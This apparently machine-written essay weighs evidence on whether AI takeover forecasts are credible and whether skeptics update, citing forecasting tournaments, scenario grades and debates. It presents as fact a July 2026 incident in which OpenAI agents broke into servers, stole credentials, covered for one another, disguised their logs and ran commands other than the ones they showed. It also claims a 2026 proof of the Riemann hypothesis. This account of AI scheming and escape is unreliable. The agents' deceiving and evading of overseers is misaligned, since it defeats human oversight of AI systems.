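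Counting the failures on each side would be misleading, because the two sides make different kinds of claim. One working machine can disprove "AI will never do this", and "AI will do this by 2010" is false if 2010 passes without it. But "AI will take over eventually" has no deadline, so nothing can disprove it while people are still around. Someone who expects takeover can therefore avoid being proved wrong by never giving a date, so Yudkowsky and Hinton deserve some credit for making predictions that could fail.

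### The 2022 forecasting tournament

People worried about AI have done better at predicting what it would be able to do. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers asked 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters to estimate the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. They also asked many questions that would be settled sooner, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

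By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had assigned to the outcome of each test.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
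| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four results came largely from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are much weaker evidence than that. The experts were surprised too, since they gave each outcome less than an even chance.

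Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly. The typical member of either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

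Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worry about AI, also bet on the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) reports that he gave a gold medal by 2025 an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky won, which gives a likelihood ratio of two in favour of his judgment. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his estimate of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He also warned that the bet was more a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in than of any deep view about intelligence.

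The medal depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the winning models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was far beyond the models. That caution was sensible in August 2025, but it no longer supports doubts that AI can do serious mathematics, because a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

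### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. The story began with models that predict text, followed by chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents that work together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he "got it all right" before listing exceptions. For example, he had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022.

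*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right or unclear, and seven wrong. He was right about seven of the nine predictions for 2022 but only seven of the 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide. Still, most stories of how things might go would have scored far worse than Kokotajlo's.

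His later scenario, *AI 2027*, is running late. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress has come at about 65% of the predicted pace. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, though the ten that were only on track could still fail.

### From capabilities to takeover

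A good record on AI capabilities is a reason to trust someone's next forecast about capabilities, but takeover also depends on whether AIs would want control and whether human defences would fail. Suppose a skeptic sees a 40% chance of sufficiently capable AI, a 20% chance that such an AI would try to take over, and a 25% chance that the attempt would succeed. Her estimate of takeover is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2%. If she becomes certain of capable AI because of Kokotajlo's record, her estimate rises to 5%. If she had already given capable AI a 90% chance, her estimate rises only from 4.5% to 5%.

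The tournament results support keeping these questions separate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and how much long-term danger they expected. The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts did give lower estimates of catastrophe from every source, but that is a different skill from predicting events.

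Kokotajlo also made mistakes that bear on takeover, which depends on how people and institutions respond and on how fast anyone can build things. His grader thought his technical predictions were generally better than his predictions about society. He wrongly expected AI propaganda to become so effective that liberals and conservatives would end up with separate versions of the internet. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as companies opened new factories, but most of those factories were late.

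In an interview in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo rejects the idea that he overestimates how fast AI changes the physical world. His earlier story underestimated AI in two ways. It included no self-driving cars, and it predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots in 2026, when the true number is over a billion. When Clara Collier asked how far the success of his predictions should move her towards his view of the future, he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," and pointed out that *AI 2027* requires more technological leaps than the earlier story did.

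### Krueger's heuristics

Many people reject the case for expecting takeover without studying it, and they may be right to, because nobody has time to study every alarming idea. David Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* gives eight rules of thumb that would lead a busy machine learning researcher to ignore the case. Krueger takes the danger seriously, but he wrote the list in the voice of someone who had barely encountered the arguments. One commenter, a senior safety researcher, complained that this made some of the rules straw men. Several of the rules have also lost their force since Krueger wrote the list.

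| Rule of thumb | How it applies at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders are worried | No longer applies, since Hinton and other leading researchers are |
| Alarm about new technology has a poor record | Still counts against the case |
| Nobody can explain how it would happen | Applies less, since *AI 2027* gives a detailed account, though Kaveh finds its physical steps implausible |
| It comes from science fiction | Never worth much, since fiction also had submarines and moon landings |
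| Nobody can test it | Applies to the conclusion, but tests now bear on some of the premises |
| It is too extreme | Still counts against the case |
| The AIs I train are stupid | No longer applies |
| It is too far off to think about | Much weaker |

The rule that we should discount alarmists because earlier ones were wrong relies on the same reasoning as the proposal to discount bottleneck objections, so the same doubts apply. Warnings about trains, pesticides and nuclear war have little in common except alarm. Predictions of human extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. A perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence against them than it would be against predictions of famine.

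The rule about extreme predictions is stronger. Kokotajlo objects that an economist who followed it two hundred years ago would have refused to believe in the Industrial Revolution. Collier replies that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they were not about to live through such a revolution. Both are right, so extreme claims should start with a low probability, but good evidence should be able to raise it.

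### Cegłowski and the cat

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb that he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He laid out Bostrom's case fairly and then attacked it with what MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) counts as 22 arguments. Half are about AI itself and the rest are about what believing in superintelligence does to people.

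One argument in the first group, from Cegłowski, is that Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat but could not have made one get into its carrier. MIRI answers that an AI could hire someone to do it, and that people, unlike cats, respond to words and money. GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a puzzle for it, which suggests that MIRI is right about small errands. Cegłowski also recalls the Australian army's failed campaign against emus in the 1930s. MIRI replies that repeated contests favour the cleverer side, and gives the example of rats, which people once fought with clubs and now fight with poison and birth control. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because people could study an AI's methods and pass laws against them, which rats can't do to us.

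Cegłowski also argues that a lone genius on a desert island achieves little, because power comes from civilisation. MIRI says a single rack of computers could hold "multiple villages of Einsteins" that share whatever each one learns. OpenAI's agents worked somewhat like this when they pooled their discoveries in July 2026. But they did it on a company's servers, with electricity and chips that people supplied, so Cegłowski was partly right.

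Two of Cegłowski's arguments are unusual because bottleneck objections can fail without weakening them. He had a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft, and he suggests that a superintelligence might be just as unambitious. MIRI grants that people might build AIs with limited goals, but says that companies will make more money from AIs that pursue their goals harder. This dispute about motives remains open. Cegłowski also remarks that people who can't build a secure webcam won't write a perfect moral code for a machine. MIRI agrees, and says this is why nobody should try to get everything right the first time. Skeptics might hesitate to use this argument, since it is at least as good a reason to worry as not to.

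The second half of the talk compares people who believe in superintelligence to members of a cult, with grand stakes, strange beliefs and a hero complex. MIRI replies that such resemblances can't be used to distinguish true strange beliefs from false ones. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI says a useful argument is one that is more likely to work when its conclusion is true. By that standard, the cult comparison deserves a little weight before we have looked at the evidence and very little afterwards. The same is true of telling a skeptic that people like her are always wrong.

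### Williams on direction and speed

MIRI also listed five of its beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make it more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that AIs could improve themselves in a feedback loop "with doubling times closer to weeks than to years". Such a loop now seems to have started, and its effect is substantial, though far short of the basement scenario. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) reports METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR also judges that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself probably explains most of the current acceleration.

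Dan Williams, who calls himself a "responsible" AI skeptic, affectionately uses "crazy" for people who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, far surpass every human soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly. He thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, have more uneven abilities, and change society more gradually than these people expect. Those are reasons to doubt the speed and scale of the predicted changes, but not their direction. Since he knows of no decisive skeptical argument, he thinks even skeptics should want governments and companies to allow for the possibility that the people he calls crazy are right.

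This fits the record on both sides. People who set early dates have often been wrong, and so have people who said that AI would never do something. But being right about direction is a low standard, which Hinton's remark about radiologists would meet. A forecast without a date can hardly fail as long as AI keeps improving.

Williams's three claims are also about what AI will be able to do and how much it will change, and none of them is that AI will take control. Slower progress only gives people more time, so a skeptic about takeover still has to argue that they would use it well or that AIs would not seek control. The tournament and Kokotajlo's scenario provide little evidence about either.

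## Do skeptics change their minds when an objection fails?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much skeptics should change their minds when an objection fails, but not how much they actually do. Researchers have tried to measure this by paying skeptics to argue with people who fear AI, and by polling an audience before and after a talk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test, since everyone got the same news at about the same time.

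### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to answer this question took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart on the danger from AI, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this. It brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had suggested many of the concerned participants.

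The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's beliefs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

After the debate, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Five skeptics raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, but four lowered theirs. Six concerned participants became less worried, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to react to GPT-4.

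The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than takeover, as extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. An AI that ruled over eight billion living people would not have counted. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think this kind of takeover more likely. The results therefore show how little participants changed their minds about extinction and collapse, and we can only guess how their views on takeover changed.

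Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. When the researchers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, their answers largely matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and skeptics knew that concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to make advanced AI safe. However, a few participants complained that the other side had missed the point, and people can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing.

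A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that if a long argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This favours the skeptics, but their arguments also failed to move the concerned group, several of whom had good forecasting records. Superforecasters had also predicted less accurately than experts what AI would achieve by 2025, which makes their resistance slightly weaker evidence against the argument.

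Both groups may have reasoned well and still ended up far apart. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start from identical beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that assuming identical starting beliefs is a problem in practice, and the two groups' starting beliefs plainly differed. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

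### What would have changed their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might settle the argument, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all the questions were about what would happen by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event, and the probability they would give to catastrophe if that event happened.

The question that was expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and expected to raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, so these skeptics would have treated the finding as strong evidence.

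Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, mostly because the concerned group would relax slightly if 2030 came without such a finding. If the finding came, the two sides could end up further apart. For example, a skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake would go from 0.20% to 0.22%, while a concerned participant they call Yael would go from about 23% to 30.5%.

People can react so differently to the same event because they imagine different versions of it. Another skeptic, James, pointed out that an AI might pass the test "only barely" and that a pass would probably lead people to work harder on safety. Some concerned participants even said a pass would reassure them, because it would mean the evaluators had caught the problem in time.

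The events of July 2026 met part of this test. OpenAI's agents acquired credentials and access to other people's servers, but they stayed on OpenAI's computers and stopped when people ended their runs. People may find it hard to agree on whether a future incident meets the rest. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the copies would only have to restart one another or would have to break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

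Many advances in AI would hardly change the skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The skeptics already gave a 90% chance to AI that could outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so this small difference wasn't stubbornness. They disagreed with the concerned group mainly about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

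So much of this skepticism was about delay, and refuting the claim that AI could *never* do something would not have addressed it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that people differed mainly in their beliefs about what would cause what, and much less in their moral values.

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves would change their minds (superforecasters for the skeptics, prominent alignment researchers for the concerned group). The median skeptic would not have changed their own estimate at all if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. If so, the failure of an objection could persuade many skeptics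 indirectly, by first persuading a few whom the others respect.

### Superforecasters in 2026

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters and experts rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06.

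On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median forecast was 2028, and the experts' was 2030, for AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

However, about 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The published results don't cover takeover, and the survey closed two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the results do show that members of the group most of the 2023 skeptics came from can change their forecasts of what AI will do by a fair amount, which makes it harder to attribute their low estimates of catastrophe to a refusal to consider the evidence.

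### Talks and conversations

An hour of argument can shift the views of people who haven't heard it before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience when Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him and the audience asked questions. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. That outcome is closer to takeover than the one in the 2023 study.

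Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. That pattern is reasonable, because someone who already knows an argument has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again.

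But the respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they began far more worried than most AI researchers. The poll had no comparison group, and some people may have given a higher number to be polite. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The poll is better evidence about newcomers than about skeptics with settled objections.

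Facts can shift settled beliefs on some other subjects. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, belief fell by an average of 11.6 points. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was much less effective. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, which leave records to check, and no record can show whether an AI will take over. The skeptics in the 2023 study had a similar preference for concrete evidence. They were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations.

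Long arguments about subjects other than AI can also end without a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### Reactions to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 both skeptics and people who were already worried got a real demonstration. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was unusually open about how much it surprised her. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) summarises five things she said she had been wrong about. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were after the answers to their tests, and that reports of them leaving notes might be exaggerated. She hadn't expected them to risk their own scores for one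 another, or to work so hard at disguising their records. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

Cotra became more alarmed overall. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She gave no before-and-after estimates, so we can't say how far her view moved. Her five surprises are a warning to anyone who made up their mind in July, because she knew the field well and still formed a badly mistaken picture from the early reports.

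Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first PhDs in AI in 1979, did not change his mind about takeover. In an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the fear that AI systems will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He took agents more seriously than chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and he wanted the public to worry about issues like cybersecurity and product liability. The incidents fit that view. OpenAI's agents showed no sign of resentment, so their behaviour isn't evidence for the story Kaplan rejects. But most people who fear takeover are thinking of something closer to the paperclip story, which involves no resentment, so Kaplan's remark doesn't address their concern.

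Jake Steckler didn't change his mind either, and he had a better reason. He accepts that the incidents "warrant serious concern", and even that some people who fear takeover correctly predicted the course of the early ones. But he denies that the incidents foreshadow AI overthrowing governments by force. He never relied on sandboxes, and his argument about military equipment already allowed for an AI that controlled the internet, so a break-in at one company doesn't weaken his case. He also thinks talk of takeover may be counterproductive, because officials who would act on smaller, more immediate dangers from military AI are likely to dismiss it.

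The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, an archive of data from the 2023 study, includes a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people by 2030, and would have kept the 3% estimate whether or not it happened. This is consistent if Eve thinks such an attack is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. More news of cyberattacks won't change Eve's estimate, so an opponent has to challenge that belief.

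Other writers also kept their conclusions. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, remained more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Glyn Moody called the word "rogue" misleading, but granted that it was hard to describe what the agents had done without human terms. On the other side, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. These examples don't show how many skeptics changed their minds, because people who do so often don't write about it.

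### Lakatos on rescuing a theory

A skeptic who loses one objection and raises another may be learning or making excuses. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell the difference. He noticed that scientists rarely abandon a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it. They usually keep its central claims and adjust something else, and he thought they were often right to. He judged the revised theory by whether it predicted something new and whether any of those predictions came true. If the revision only explained away the failure, he counted that against the theory.

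In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted it would be. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle found that planet, Neptune, within about a degree of where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, predicting a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Anyone who then insisted that Vulcan was real but impossible to see would have learned nothing by protecting Newton's theory from the discrepancy.

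Some replies to the Hugging Face incident do badly by this standard. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects several from social media. One was that the attack was a marketing stunt. This could be tested, because if it were true, outside investigators should have found that OpenAI had exaggerated. They found an attack far larger than the early reports suggested. Another was that agents have no real intentions, so there is nothing to worry about. This is compatible with anything the agents might do next, and a break-in harms a company whether or not the agents have real intentions.

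A third reply was that the agents had merely imitated hacker stories in their training data. Platformer considers this irrelevant, but the reply could gain some credibility from a test. If it is right, models trained without such stories should break out less often, and a developer could check that.

Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents were not "hacking" but were badly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. Denying that this was hacking predicts nothing, and it is hard to reconcile with the stolen credentials and the security flaws that the agents exploited. Blaming the restrictions is more promising, because it implies that equally capable agents will stay in their sandboxes once developers restrict them properly. If they keep escaping from much better sandboxes, Higgins's explanation will have failed.

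### Changing the objection and changing the date

A skeptic who used to say that people could contain an AI might say, after July 2026, that it would still lack physical control. This isn't suspicious if she believed both things all along, but her estimate of the risk should rise because one of the two barriers has failed. Suppose that last year she gave AI a 10% chance of escaping containment and a 10% chance of then gaining physical control, or 1% overall. Once she accepts that containment has failed, her estimate should be 10%. To stay at 1%, she would have to cut the chance of physical control to 1% just when she needed a lower number. She may have a good argument for that cut, but she should be able to give it.

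If physical control is a new objection for her, she can earn credit for it by predicting something her opponents don't expect. Predicting that no robot army will appear in 2027 wouldn't count, since most people who fear takeover would agree. Steckler doubts that the US military will hand over much control to AI, so a skeptic could predict that in 2032 the military will still be able to fight with its AI systems switched off. If that turns out to be true while agents have become far better at breaking into computers, she will appear to have found a real bottleneck when she moved from containment to physical control.

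The same question applies to people who expect takeover when they change their forecasts. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed back their AGI forecasts during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. This looks like an honest response to evidence, because someone who was only protecting a failed prophecy would have little reason to move the date closer again.

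Their group also makes short-term predictions that can turn out wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports its staff's results in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. Out of 413 entrants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen and Kokotajlo's worst predictions were about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where they expected faster progress than there was. These results are some reason to trust their views on how quickly AI improves, but they are not yet evidence that the improvement ends in takeover.

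To earn that, a believer who moves their predicted takeover date from 2027 to 2030 would have to name something we should see in 2028 that a skeptic wouldn't expect. Cotra has come close. In August 2026 she predicted that within about six months, advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation of their own running inside an AI company. Few skeptics would predict the same, and the date is near. But she predicted only that agents would be able to do this, so finding no such operation by spring 2027 wouldn't prove her wrong, and a well-hidden one might go unnoticed.
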